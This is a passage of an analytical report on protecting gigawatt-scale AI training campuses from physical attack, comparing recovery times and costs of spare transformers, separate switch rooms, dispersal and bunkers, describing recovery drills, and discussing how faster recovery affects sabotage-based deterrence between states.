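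Selective hardening would leave nearly all of this investment exposed. Shelters would cover 14 transformers worth about $98 million, or 0.3% of the total. Separate rooms would limit how many core switches one fire could destroy, but an attack on every hall would destroy them all. The owner would then need more than $30 billion for new buildings and equipment. The recovery times below assume the owner could raise this money at once.

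### How long each repair takes

| Task | Range | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New power transformers | 12 to 40 months | 29 months | American average, with the shortest and longest waits quoted earlier |
| Installing stored transformers | Up to 2 months | 2 months | Assumption, more cautious than the 2012 trial |
| Rebuilding every hall | 12 to 29 months | 18 months | Abilene's pace for the upper figure; the others are assumptions |
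| New core switches and optics | 12 to 18 months | 15 months | RETN's delivery times, applied to the whole core |
| 485,000 new accelerators | 6 to 12 months | 9 months | Assumption, longer than most quoted waits because the order is so large |
| New outdoor cooling equipment | 4 to 12 months | 8 months | Assumption |
| Retraining a lost model | 3 to 6 months | 4.5 months | Assumption |

The earlier invented example allowed ten months for new halls, which would be very fast for a whole gigawatt. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing a roof and starting operation, so even a 12-month rebuild would leave seven months to clear the ruins and put up the buildings. According to ambitioncapital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that an American AI supercomputer takes about three years from breaking ground. Rebuilding on a prepared site should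 be quicker.

### Recovery times under the four options

The options differ as follows.

- No protection: The developer has one campus, with all its core switches in one hall and no copies of the weights off the site.
- Selective hardening: The same campus has distant copies of the weights, a shelter and a spare for each of the 14 transformers, and spare switchgear. Its core network is in four rooms, with spares for a quarter of it.
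- Dispersal: The developer has five distant campuses of 200 MW, each with a copy of the weights but no spares. The attacker strikes one campus at a time.
- Fully hardened halls: Protected structures contain the halls, the core network and the power equipment, and they withstand the attack. The equipment that releases heat outdoors is still exposed.

Recovery here means the developer can again train at 90% of its original speed. The table gives central estimates in months, with ranges in brackets. An attack that destroys all the halls also destroys any exposed power and cooling equipment. The times leave out the month or two of final testing that every option would need after major repairs.

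| Damage | No protection | Selective hardening | Dispersal | Fully hardened halls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment lost, halls intact | 29 (12–40) | 0–2 | 80% keeps running; recovery in 29 (12–40) | 0 |
| One hall burned, with core switches inside | 15 (12–18) | 0 | 80% keeps running; recovery in 15 (12–18) | 0 |
| All halls on one campus destroyed | 29 (12–40), plus 3–6 for retraining | 18 (12–29) | 80% keeps running; recovery in 29 (12–40) | 8 (4–12) |
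| Repeated strikes | 58 (24–80), plus 3–6 for retraining | 36 (24–58) | 60% keeps running after strikes on two campuses; recovery 29 (12–40) after the second | 16 (8–24) |

For the single campus, the last row assumes the attacker strikes again just before the site reopens. The developer with selective hardening orders new spares after the first strike, so they usually arrive before the second set of halls is ready.

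The figure of zero for selective hardening after a hall fire depends on the earlier network example, in which a cluster with three quarters of its core bandwidth trained at 92% of its original speed. A hall of about 5,000 accelerators would hold only 1% of this site's total, so the cluster would still run at about 91%. If the burned hall had no core switches, even the unprotected site would lose only that 1% of its accelerators.

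Selective hardening therefore does nearly as well as a bunker when an attack hits the power supply or the core network, but much worse when the attack destroys the halls. The developer would still have its model and transformers but would wait a year or more for somewhere to use them. Dispersal is the only option that keeps most of the computing capacity running through such an attack.

The 80% is the combined capacity of four campuses. Customers and researchers could use it immediately, but a single training run could use all of it only if fast links joined the sites. Google has trained a model across several data centers, so this is possible. A run that could not span sites would be limited to one campus's 200 MW even before the attack, which is a drawback of dispersal in peacetime.

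### What would change the ranking

The comparison depends most on how long the halls take to rebuild. Under the central estimates, spare transformers cut the recovery from a destroyed campus by 11 months because new halls are ready before new transformers. The spares would save no time if the halls took 29 months, or if the developer could buy transformers within 12 to 14 months, as the broker Patrick Tarver claims. In either case, the only advantage of selective hardening over no protection after such an attack would be that the developer would not have to retrain its model.

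If the halls could be rebuilt faster, in 12 months, and the transformers were safe, the longest wait could be for core optics, at up to 18 months. Spares for a quarter of the core would then not be enough.

Access to another finished hall with power and cooling would change the result even more, because the developer could restart as soon as it had accelerators and network equipment. Orders already placed for those parts would then be worth more than spare transformers. But such halls are scarce. An industry executive quoted by ambitioncapital complained of having chips in stock but no powered buildings to put them in.

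How well dispersal protects a developer depends on how many campuses the attacker can reach. An attacker with a few expensive missiles would find five campuses much harder to disable than one. *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026) argues that cheap drones have turned concentrated infrastructure from a cost advantage into a security risk, but cheap drones also make it easier to attack five campuses. If all five burned, the developer would have no computing capacity left, and it would lose its model too unless it had another copy elsewhere.

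The estimate for hardened halls is the least reliable, because it assumes that the structures hold. If they failed, the developer would have to rebuild a bunker instead of an ordinary hall. The eight-month recovery also depends on the outdoor cooling equipment, so storing spare pumps, fans and cooling units might shorten the recovery more cheaply than thicker walls would.

### The claim that hardening is ruinously expensive

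Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state cannot prevent attacks on its AI project by burying it. They write that above-ground data centers cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles, so the state would have to dig deep. They expect construction to take three to five times as long as usual and the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and fitting in ten times as many chips later would be nearly impossible. Insiders and hackers could still reach the project, and a rival could sabotage it during the long construction.

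Published estimates of the extra cost are much lower. Denis Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting told Vedomosti that a buried data center costs 30 to 40% more than a surface one of similar capacity and reliability. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites Larry Hall, who sells bunker space in Kansas and puts construction in a bunker at over $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost of building above ground. If these premiums applied to the imaginary site's entire $12 billion facility cost, hardening would add between $3.6 billion and $12 billion.

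Neither estimate was made for a gigawatt site. Most of Hall's clients want a building smaller than a city block, and the Russian plans Patrikeev discussed are mainly a response to drones. A bunker deep enough to survive heavy missiles would cost more, and nobody has published a price for removing a gigawatt of heat from one. Even so, $200 billion would be more than five times the cost of the surface site. Hendrycks and colleagues do not give the cluster's size or show how they reached their figure, and they may have had a much larger project in mind. They reasonably conclude that full hardening is very expensive, but they have not shown that it would cost $200 billion.

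Their argument about time is stronger. Hall expects an underground data center to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. The capacity of the largest site is doubling every seven months, so a developer building underground would open at least one doubling behind a competitor building on the surface. If construction took three times as long as at Abilene, the developer would open almost five years behind.

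A certain delay during construction is a lot to accept in order to avoid a possible delay after an attack. Suppose a bunker takes an extra year to build and would shorten recovery from 18 months to eight. Even if an attack on the halls were certain, the developer would lose 12 months to construction and save only 10. The bunker could still save time overall if the halls were attacked repeatedly, and it would save the accelerators, but a single attack would not be enough for a developer in a race to justify it on speed.

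Bunkers are also harder to expand, because the owner has to excavate more space without damaging what is already there, while the owner of a surface campus can build another hall on the next field. Jones reports that building underground complicates both maintenance and expansion. Data centers can also be attacked during construction. *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (The Insider, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones attacked an unfinished Sberbank data center in Russia's Saratov region in October 2026.

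Selective hardening avoids most of these objections. It needs no excavation, and builders can put up transformer shelters and separate switch rooms along with the rest of the campus. If the site doubled in size, the owner could buy more spares without rebuilding the existing protection. But Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about preventing damage, and selective hardening prevents very little of it, so their claim that a capable state could disable the cluster still holds. Selective hardening shortens the outage from more than two years to two months or less if the attacker destroys only the power equipment, but the outage would still last about a year and a half if the attacker destroyed the halls.

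### What each dollar buys

The next table compares the cost of each measure with the computing it would save after the kind of damage it suits best. A saving of one month means one month of the full cluster's work. The last two rows show only the computing saved beyond what selective hardening would save.

| Measure | Cost | Damage | Months saved | Months saved per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
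| Core network in four rooms | $50 million (assumed) | Hall with core switches burned | About 14 | 27 |
| Distant copies of the weights | $20 million (assumed) | All halls destroyed | 3 to 6 | 15 to 30 |
| Spare and sheltered transformers, spare switchgear | $200 million ($60 million of it assumed, for switchgear) | Power equipment lost | About 27 | 14 |
| Spares for a quarter of the core | $360 million | Hall with core switches burned | About 1 | 0.3 |
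| 5,000 stored accelerators | $350 million | One ordinary hall burned | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A sixth 200 MW campus | $7.6 billion | All halls on one campus destroyed | 18 | 0.2 |
| Fully hardened halls | $3.6 billion to $12 billion | All halls destroyed | 6 to 14 | 0.05 to 0.4 |

The selective plan consists of the first four measures and would cost about $630 million, or 1.7% of the site's price. It leaves out the stored accelerators, which would restore 1% of the cluster about four months early. The core spares cost more here than in the earlier network example because this cluster is 3.7 times as large.

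Separate switch rooms are far better value than spare switches at a new site. At an existing site with the whole core in one room, the spares would be worth more, because they would restore a little over half the training speed about a month after a fire, saving roughly eight months of work.

The transformer price assumed here could be too low. Bernstein puts transformers at about 5% of capital cost, or $1.75 billion per gigawatt, though that figure probably includes smaller units and perhaps installation. But even if the 14 spares cost ten times as much as assumed, the power package would cost about $1.1 billion and still save around 2.5 months per $100 million, many times more than a bunker would save for the same money.

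The sixth campus looks poor in the table partly because the comparison leaves out its peacetime use. It would train models or serve customers like any other campus, and if one of the six 200 MW campuses were lost, the developer would still have a full gigawatt. A growing developer would probably build that capacity anyway, so the real cost of dispersal is the extra land, power connections, staff and long-distance links. No published figure covers these for a frontier cluster.

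The value of a lost month is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or about $700 million a month, most of which the owner pays even when the site is idle. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW site more than $500 million over its life, so ten such sites, totaling one gigawatt, would lose more than $400 million for each month of delay. Neither estimate includes losses from falling behind in the AI race, which could be much larger.

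At those values, a 27-month outage would cost about $11 billion to $19 billion. The $200 million power package would pay for itself if the chance of losing all the power equipment during the site's life were more than one or two percent. An owner who seriously fears attack would probably put the chance higher than that.

Hardening whole halls requires a much higher chance of attack to be worthwhile than selective hardening does. If it worked, it would save more than $30 billion of buildings and equipment and 6 to 14 months of computing. With computing valued at $700 million a month, the total benefit would be roughly $34 billion to $40 billion. Construction would cost $3.6 billion to $12 billion, and opening a year late would cost about $5 billion more. To justify that, the chance of an attack that would destroy ordinary halls would have to be between about a fifth and a half, or higher if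 the hardened halls might fail.

That condition could hold in a war zone but is less likely to hold in the interior of a large country. Vogt and Kollars, in their June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, expect that being within national borders will protect most American and Chinese data centers from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. They also warn that an economy dependent on a few dozen huge campuses, such as an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, would need plans to protect them from sabotage and conventional strikes, but they do not say which form of protection to choose.

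### The UAE's redesign

The United Arab Emirates is considering a mix of all these approaches. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 11 September carried by The Straits Times, draws on six people familiar with plans for a 5-gigawatt AI project. The project was originally designed as a single campus of about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, but four of the sources said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

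Officials were also considering building some facilities underground. Those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains. Three sources said the redesign included air defences, with drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling systems.

The first phase, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, would go ahead largely as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack. The later phases would move elsewhere, which is cheapest to do now because the developer has not yet built those halls and would not have to split up a working cluster.

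The reported plan may still change. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final design, or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review for security and resilience. This does not rule out a redesign, since the first phase could stay on schedule while planners moved the rest. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described a one-gigawatt cluster within a five-gigawatt campus.

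If the sources are right, the UAE would reserve the most expensive protection for a small part of the project. Storing and processing military data might take only a few megawatts, which would avoid the worst cooling and expansion problems of a gigawatt site built underground. The backup power and cooling would help the surface halls much as the spares do in the selective plan, provided one attack could not destroy both the main systems and the backups.

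Russia has adopted a similar division. In October 2026, its digital ministry approved recommendations that sort critical data centers into three categories, The Insider reports. New strategic facilities, whose failure would disrupt government for at least an hour, should go underground or into bunkers. Existing data centers should be made harder to see from the air and surrounded with layers of defences. The measures could raise operators' prices by as much as 10%. The state telecoms company Rostelecom offers a backup site with copies of the data, services spread over distant sites or, for the gravest threats, a buried data center, according to Vedomosti. It chooses among them based on each customer's needs and budget.

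Dispersal makes each air-defence battery less useful, because interceptors around one large campus protect every hall, transformer and cooling unit on it. If the UAE spreads the same five gigawatts over several sites, it will need more batteries or have to leave some sites with less cover. It could put the batteries first around the sites with the largest clusters and rely on spare transformers and cooling equipment at the others.

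## Testing whether the plan would work

The recovery times compared above assume that the spares fit, that engineers can read the backups and that enough trained people are free to do the work. A developer can check much of this before an attack, but each test has to cover one part of the recovery, because testing all of it at once would mean destroying a gigawatt campus. The planner then recalculates the critical path using the measured times instead of the estimates.

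### From objectives to pass marks

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines three limits. The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest outage the owner will accept. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest one system can stay down before the outage causes unacceptable harm or threatens the maximum tolerable downtime. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point in time before the outage to which the owner must be able to restore its data, so it sets how much recent work the owner may lose.

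The RTO normally has to be shorter than the tolerable downtime because staff also need time to redo lost work. Suppose an attack destroys one day of training, and the developer can wait at most 70 days for the model to get back to where it was. If only a tenth of the accelerators return at first, repeating that day's training takes ten days, so the RTO for that first tenth is 60 days.

For a cluster, an RTO should name the class of damage and the share of capacity to be restored, as well as the deadline. For example, a site can be tested against a target of "90% of training speed within two months of losing the power equipment", but "rapid recovery" is too vague to test. Some plans can be ruled out without a test. The daily courier van described earlier can leave the newest distant copy 30 hours old, so it cannot meet an RPO of 24 hours, though it might meet one of 36.

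The developer also has to decide which kinds of harm it can accept. Meta's *Lights Out Systems On* (2026) describes drills in which the company cuts power to a whole data center region without warning. Meta ruled out data loss, permanent damage to the buildings' equipment and lasting effects outside the region. It accepted brief service errors and a limited number of failed racks.

The frequencies, costs and pass marks in this table are rough suggestions for a site near one gigawatt.

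| Test | How often | Cost | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a checkpoint on different hardware | Every three months | $120,000 in rented accelerators | Copy under 36 hours old, training resumed within three days, loss as expected |
| Rebuild part of the core network from offline files | Yearly | Staff time, or about $1 million if it interrupts a live plane | Bandwidth within a few percent of an undamaged plane |
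| Install five stored racks | Every six months | A few hundred thousand dollars | Three days at full load with no fault that other racks might share |
| Move and energise a spare transformer | Before opening, then at planned replacements; oil tests yearly | Several hundred thousand dollars | In service within two months, then a week at planned load |
| Rehearse the loss of several parts | Discussion yearly, full rehearsal every two years | $1 million or more | Every deadline met with the crews actually available |

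Electricity companies' test schedules offer some comparison. According to Graham's *GridEx VIII*, American grid standards require tests of incident response plans at least every 15 months under one rule and every 36 months under another. New Zealand's electricity industry began holding yearly exercises in 2022, after a power cut affected more than 34,000 households, according to the Electricity Authority's *Industry Exercise 2025 report*. Training code changes much faster than a substation, so checkpoints need more frequent tests than transformers.

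### Restoring a checkpoint on different hardware

Engineers first disconnect a second site from the home campus, to find out whether the run still needs a password server or software library at home. The team then gathers enough keyholders to decrypt the offline copy of the weights and loads it onto a different model of accelerator at the second site.

Engineers then check the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The original run's log records the loss at every step, so they can replay the steps that followed the checkpoint, on the same documents, and compare the losses. Different chips round numbers differently, so a gap much smaller than the usual variation between steps is probably harmless.

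The kind of mismatch helps to locate the fault:

- A loss that is far too high at the first step suggests damaged weights or the wrong number format.
- A loss that starts correctly and then jumps suggests a missing optimizer state.
- A loss below the logged value may mean that the run is rereading documents it has already learned from.

Eight racks with 576 accelerators have ample memory for a two-trillion-parameter model's training state, but they are slow. A step that takes 12 seconds on 400,000 accelerators would take them about 2.3 hours, so a one-day test covers about ten steps. That should expose a missing file or a badly wrong setting. It would not reveal a slow drift or any tampering that happened before the backup, because the test would reproduce that tampering.

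### Rebuilding the network and starting stored racks

For the network test, engineers erase some spare switches and reload them using only the offline copies of the software, licences, settings and cable map. They then connect the switches to one plane of the core network while that plane is out of use. Common problems would be an expired licence, settings written for an older software version, a map that no longer matches the fibres, or a login that needs a server in the hall assumed to have burned.

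Switching off one plane of eight would lengthen the 12-second training step in the earlier example to about 12.4 seconds. At a site with 400,000 accelerators, eight hours of this would waste about $1 million of computing at the short-term rent quoted earlier. A new campus can run the test before it opens for little more than the cost of staff time. Meta also began with regions that were not yet in service, along with replicas of live ones. It then cut power to its newest and smallest live regions, and later to large ones that held AI workloads.

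A test of stored racks should begin at the warehouse and end with several days at full load. Leaks, corroded contacts, missing hoses and outdated firmware all count as failures. Even if five racks pass, many of the others may still be faulty. If seven racks in a reserve of 70 are faulty, a random sample of five has a 58% chance of missing all of them, compared with 8% for a sample of 20. Small samples are better at finding faults that every rack shares, such as a firmware bug. The developer can leave the tested racks in the hall and send five older ones back to storage, so the sample changes each time.

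A developer that relies on rented accelerators should test the contract instead, by asking the provider to hand over some machines for a day. Swanson and colleagues warn that several customers may have contracts for the same backup site, which may not have room for them all. A test won't reveal this if no other customer needs the site that day, so the developer also needs to know how many other customers have the same right and who gets priority.

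### Moving and energising a spare transformer

Plans for spare transformers often assume that the spare will be easy to transport. PJM's *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces*, guidance from a large American grid operator, assumes that the spare can directly replace the failed unit and be transported within several days to about two weeks. It warns that recovery can otherwise take considerably longer.

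In 2015, the Iowa utility MidAmerican Energy needed to replace an ageing transformer that weighed about 204 tonnes, and used the job to test how fast it could work. The replacement took 45 days, half the usual three months (Sobczak and Behr, 2015, *Hulking transformers prove a challenge for vulnerable grid*). The two months assumed for stored transformers in the comparison above would be enough for a team that had practised, but not for one working at the normal pace. The drill probably cost little extra, because MidAmerican had to move the transformer anyway.

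The 2012 recovery transformer trial took less than six days. T&D World reports that monitors from the Idaho National Laboratory allowed the crews only minimal preparation at the receiving site, so the trial was more than a manufacturer's demonstration. But in the following year the utility had to schedule four outages to correct the units' grounding. A newly energized transformer may still need work, so passing the test should also require a period of operation under load.

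The full test is difficult at a site with no spare capacity, where a week without one transformer would waste the $43 million of computing estimated earlier. It is therefore best done before the site opens or during a planned replacement. At other times, crews can test the oil and briefly energise the spare with nothing connected to its output.

### Losing several parts at once

Suppose the same 40 technicians need three weeks to rebuild the core network and four weeks to install the stored racks. Each job meets a five-week deadline when tested separately, but if an attack destroys both the network and the racks, the technicians need seven weeks. Repairs can also compete for a crane, an access road or the one engineer who understands the switchgear.

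Other problems appear only when the backup fails along with the original. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Google's annual disaster drill as it stood in 2012. One year, the drill simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters. Google shut down a data center, and some teams tried to move their services to their office workstations. This failed because the organisers had disconnected the offices too. If they had disabled only the data center, the move would have counted as a success. Similarly, Yandex's drills with one data center switched off did not prepare it to lose several.

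A large outage can cause trouble even when only the power fails. A Meta region is 50 to 60 times as large as the units whose failure the company normally plans for. Meta found that the software that starts every other service could depend on services that had not started yet. It now checks for these circular dependencies before it releases new software, and it keeps a recovery kit to break any that remain. In another case, the signal to shut services down also stopped the software coordinating the shutdown. The large tests mostly covered storage and databases, and Meta has not yet extended them to regions serving live customer traffic.

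Five parts can fail in 26 combinations of two or more, which is too many to rehearse. Each year, the planner can hold tabletop discussions of several combinations that caused the longest delays in the defender-attacker-defender calculation. Every two years, crews would rehearse one of these in full, with real equipment where possible. Swanson and colleagues recommend such full-scale exercises, including a move to the backup site, for the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

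The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, runs the largest exercise of this kind, GridEx, every two years. Three rounds are particularly useful for an AI site:

- November 2015: At least 350 utilities took part. The number of spare transformers was sufficient, but moving them into place still needed improvement, Sobczak and Behr report. The exercise lasted only two days, too short for repair resources to run out.
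- November 2021: Poor communication alone could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*.
- November 2025: More than 370 organisations took part, and in one scenario drones attacked a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station. Participants found that government agencies gave varying guidance on which laws apply to detecting drones, according to Utility Dive. American utilities generally do not dare to stop a drone in flight because of aviation law. The American Public Power Association dates NERC's report on the exercise to 2 March 2026.

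A developer without the staff for a large exercise could start with one of the short scenarios the organisers now offer to small utilities, and invite its electricity supplier to take part.

### Staff, contractors and site access

Google keeps key experts and managers out of its drills because a real disaster might make them unavailable. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 found it the next time, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40 callers. During a simulated power cut, a data center needed diesel. The usual approvers were out of reach and staff could not find the emergency purchasing procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

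Swanson and colleagues want staff to know their roles well enough to work without the written plan, which they may be unable to open in the first hours. They also suggest training people from another region as substitutes. At an AI site, the exercise should test whether those substitutes have the right passwords and security clearances.

Contractors will do much of the heavy work, so a drill without them would be unrealistic. In 2015, North America had only about 30 of the rail cars that carry the heaviest transformers. A haulage company may also have promised the same trailer to several customers. Contractors can also cause failures. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026), a June notice, announces a lesson about a loss of telecommunications caused by a lack of contractor oversight.

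Everyone then has to get through the gate. According to Communications of the ACM, engineers also had trouble entering the data centers during Facebook's 2021 outage. After an attack, police might close the site to search for unexploded weapons. A good drill would start outside the fence, with the badge system switched off and a crane crew that the guards have never met.

These rehearsals are expensive. Google's rehearsals involved hundreds of staff for several days and sometimes caused real outages and lost revenue. If 300 people took part for four days at $1,000 a day each, the labour alone would cost $1.2 million. Google avoids some disruption by excusing any service whose team already knows it would fail, but still records that service as a failure. An AI developer could likewise record a transformer with the wrong voltage as a failure without paying to move it.

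Drills still miss some problems. Google found many gaps in its preparations when Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, according to Network Computing's *Google Vs. Zombies*. Real chances to practise switching between data centers are rare, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes damage like that in the Gulf as nearly impossible to prepare for. A planner should therefore treat a time measured in a drill as close to the best case.

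### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should count any answer without a dated record as a failure.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does every objective name the damage, the share of capacity and the deadline? | The approved list of objectives |
| How old was the newest usable checkpoint at an hour the reviewer picked? | Capture times and a successful restore |
| Did training continue on other hardware with the home campus disconnected? | The original and restored loss logs |
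| Can the keyholders recover the key if some of them are missing? | A record of the last attempt |
| Did engineers rebuild switches using only offline files? | Bandwidth results and a corrected cable map |
| Did the sampled racks run at full load? | Fault counts, including faults that other racks may share |
| Does the spare transformer fit, and has it carried its planned load? | Voltage, impedance and load records |
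| Can the haulage company move it now? | A checked route, permit times and a reserved trailer |
| Which combination of losses causes the longest delay, and when did staff last rehearse it? | The calculation and the exercise report |
| Do any two repairs need the same crew, crane, road or supplier? | A schedule with names and quantities |
| Did substitutes and contractors take part, and did they get through the gate? | Attendance and entry times |
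| Did the planner recalculate recovery time from the measured results? | The old and new critical paths |
| Which faults from the last test remain? | A named person and a repair date for each |

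## How faster recovery affects deterrence

A developer that passed those tests could restore its power in about two months, when a rival might have counted on more than two years. Under MAIM, in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, that difference could weaken the threat itself. The argument has three steps:

1. A threat of sabotage deters a project if the expected delay is long enough to matter strategically.
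2. Selective hardening shortens that delay.
3. The threat therefore weakens, unless the attacker can repeat its strikes or enlarge them.

The argument concerns deterrence by denial, in which a state threatens to stop its target from getting what it wants. In deterrence by punishment, the state threatens something else the target values. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mostly on denial, but they also consider threats against assets unrelated to AI. Spare transformers don't protect those assets, so a state that made such threats believable might still deter a developer with an excellent recovery plan.

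### How much delay is enough

The simplest way to judge the effect of faster recovery is to compare the length of the outage with the developer's lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A developer with a six-month lead would still be about four months ahead if it lost its only large campus for two months, but almost two years behind if it lost the campus for 29 months.

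According to the estimates for the gigawatt campus above, selective hardening shortens the delay after an attack on either the power equipment or all the halls, but it changes who is ahead only after an attack on the power equipment. If all the halls are attacked, an outage of 18 months wipes out a six-month lead just as an outage of 33 months does. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise counts sabotage as effective only if it delays American AI by at least six months.

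Faster recovery could make a crisis more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that threats of sabotage would be more stable if no response were much more severe than the one before it. If a project could recover quickly from losing its transformers, an attacker whose hacking had failed might go straight to destroying data halls with people in them.

When AI progress is faster, a developer loses more progress in each month of an outage, but the effect on the race depends on the rival. Suppose AI systems that do research speed up a developer's work tenfold. In a two-month outage, the developer would then lose as much progress as it used to make in 20 months. A rival without such systems would make only two months of progress at the old pace and might still be far behind. If the rival were about to reach the same speed, two months could be enough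 for it to take the lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. If so, an attacker would have to strike before it starts. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. On that timeline, an attacker could interrupt a year-long recursion, but a two-month outage would only extend it to 14 months.

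Growth also helps a country recover, even without any hardening. Suppose its computing capacity doubles every year and an attack destroys a share f of it. If new accelerators keep arriving as planned, capacity t years later, as a multiple of the old capacity, is:

C(t) = 2ᵗ − f

Capacity returns to its old level after log₂(1 + f) years.

| Share destroyed | Time to regain the old capacity | Behind schedule after one year | Behind schedule after two years |
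|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 10 months | 4 months |

The growth rate is invented, and the new accelerators would need halls and power. An attack that also stopped chip production would remove the growth the calculation depends on. But a government could speed up recovery by pooling what survived. If an attack destroyed half of the country's capacity and the government gave the rest to a leading developer that previously had a fifth of the total, that developer would have two and a half times as much as before. Much of that capacity would be scattered over sites too small for a large training run, though.

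All of this assumes that a lead in AI is worth fighting over. James Fearon doubts it in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test either view yet. If Fearon is right, a rival has much less reason to sabotage a project.

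### Whether a threat works against a project that will recover

A developer that plans for quick repairs can accept Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that sabotage is hard to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney raise the most relevant objection, which is that a developer can rebuild destroyed data centers or move its training elsewhere, whereas nuclear retaliation is almost certain to devastate its target. In a comment below their article, one of MAIM's defenders replies that the largest projects still need huge concentrations of accelerators, which states can find and cripple. The evidence partly supports each side. Waits of more than two years for transformers show that an exposed site could be out of action for a long time, while the 2012 recovery transformer trial shows how much a suitable spare can shorten the wait.

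Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as a state whose programme a rival has sabotaged, so it might as well take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even if the state races on:

- Threats tied to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, could push the state towards safer ones.
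- The state would have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research.
- If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions.

Faster recovery strengthens the RAND objection, because a state would then lose far more by halting its programme than from an attack on its power equipment. It also weakens the second and third replies. The selective plan costs about 1.7% as much as a gigawatt campus, which would hardly slow research, though a bunker might. Spare transformers are also poor evidence of hostile intentions, because electricity companies keep them for ordinary breakdowns. The first reply holds up better, because a developer with two similar research methods might still avoid the one that could provoke an attack.

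A threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the attacker would risk escalation, since the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney responds to the concern about escalation that an attacker could start small and escalate gradually to show that it was serious. But starting small gives a target with a recovery plan time to order more spares and bring in air defences.

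In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. They think either might still risk war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex show that a nuclear-armed state can lose data centers to an enemy without using its nuclear weapons, but Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

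Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that threats or acts of sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. This is the product of three personal judgements: a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China then causes such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. To take invented numbers, if good recovery plans cut the last two chances to 50% each, the result would fall to about 18%. Delaney notes that the chances are linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

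### Repeated strikes

Barnett and Scher ask whether a state could keep sabotaging a rival for years. They suggest that usable methods might run out as each side uses them and improves its defences. This seems most likely for hacking, because engineers can close a weakness once they find it. An attacker can repeat a physical strike as long as it has weapons that get through. The Bahrain data center suffered a second attack within months, and Russia has hit Ukrainian power equipment again before crews finished repairing it. These repeat attacks happened during wars. In peacetime, a second strike would be much harder to present as a limited warning.

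Spares also run out. Suppose an attack destroys all 14 power transformers at the gigawatt campus, and crews install 14 spares within two months. If a second attack destroys those too, the site will have no power until the transformers ordered after the first attack arrive, in about month 29. Two strikes would cause roughly the same outage as one strike on a site without spares. But the second strike would have to get past defenders who had been on alert for two months, and the owner could limit the loss by keeping half the spares in storage.

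Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement based on verification. Stopping a developer determined to rebuild for that long could take repeated attacks. If the developer could replace its halls in 18 months, an attacker would have to destroy them four times to keep the campus closed for five years, and each attack could start a war.

### Earlier and wider attacks

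A rival that expects a project to become harder to disable has a reason to attack sooner. A developer that orders spare transformers may wait more than two years for delivery, and the rival may learn of the order in that time. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. Under MAIM, states should therefore avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic step.

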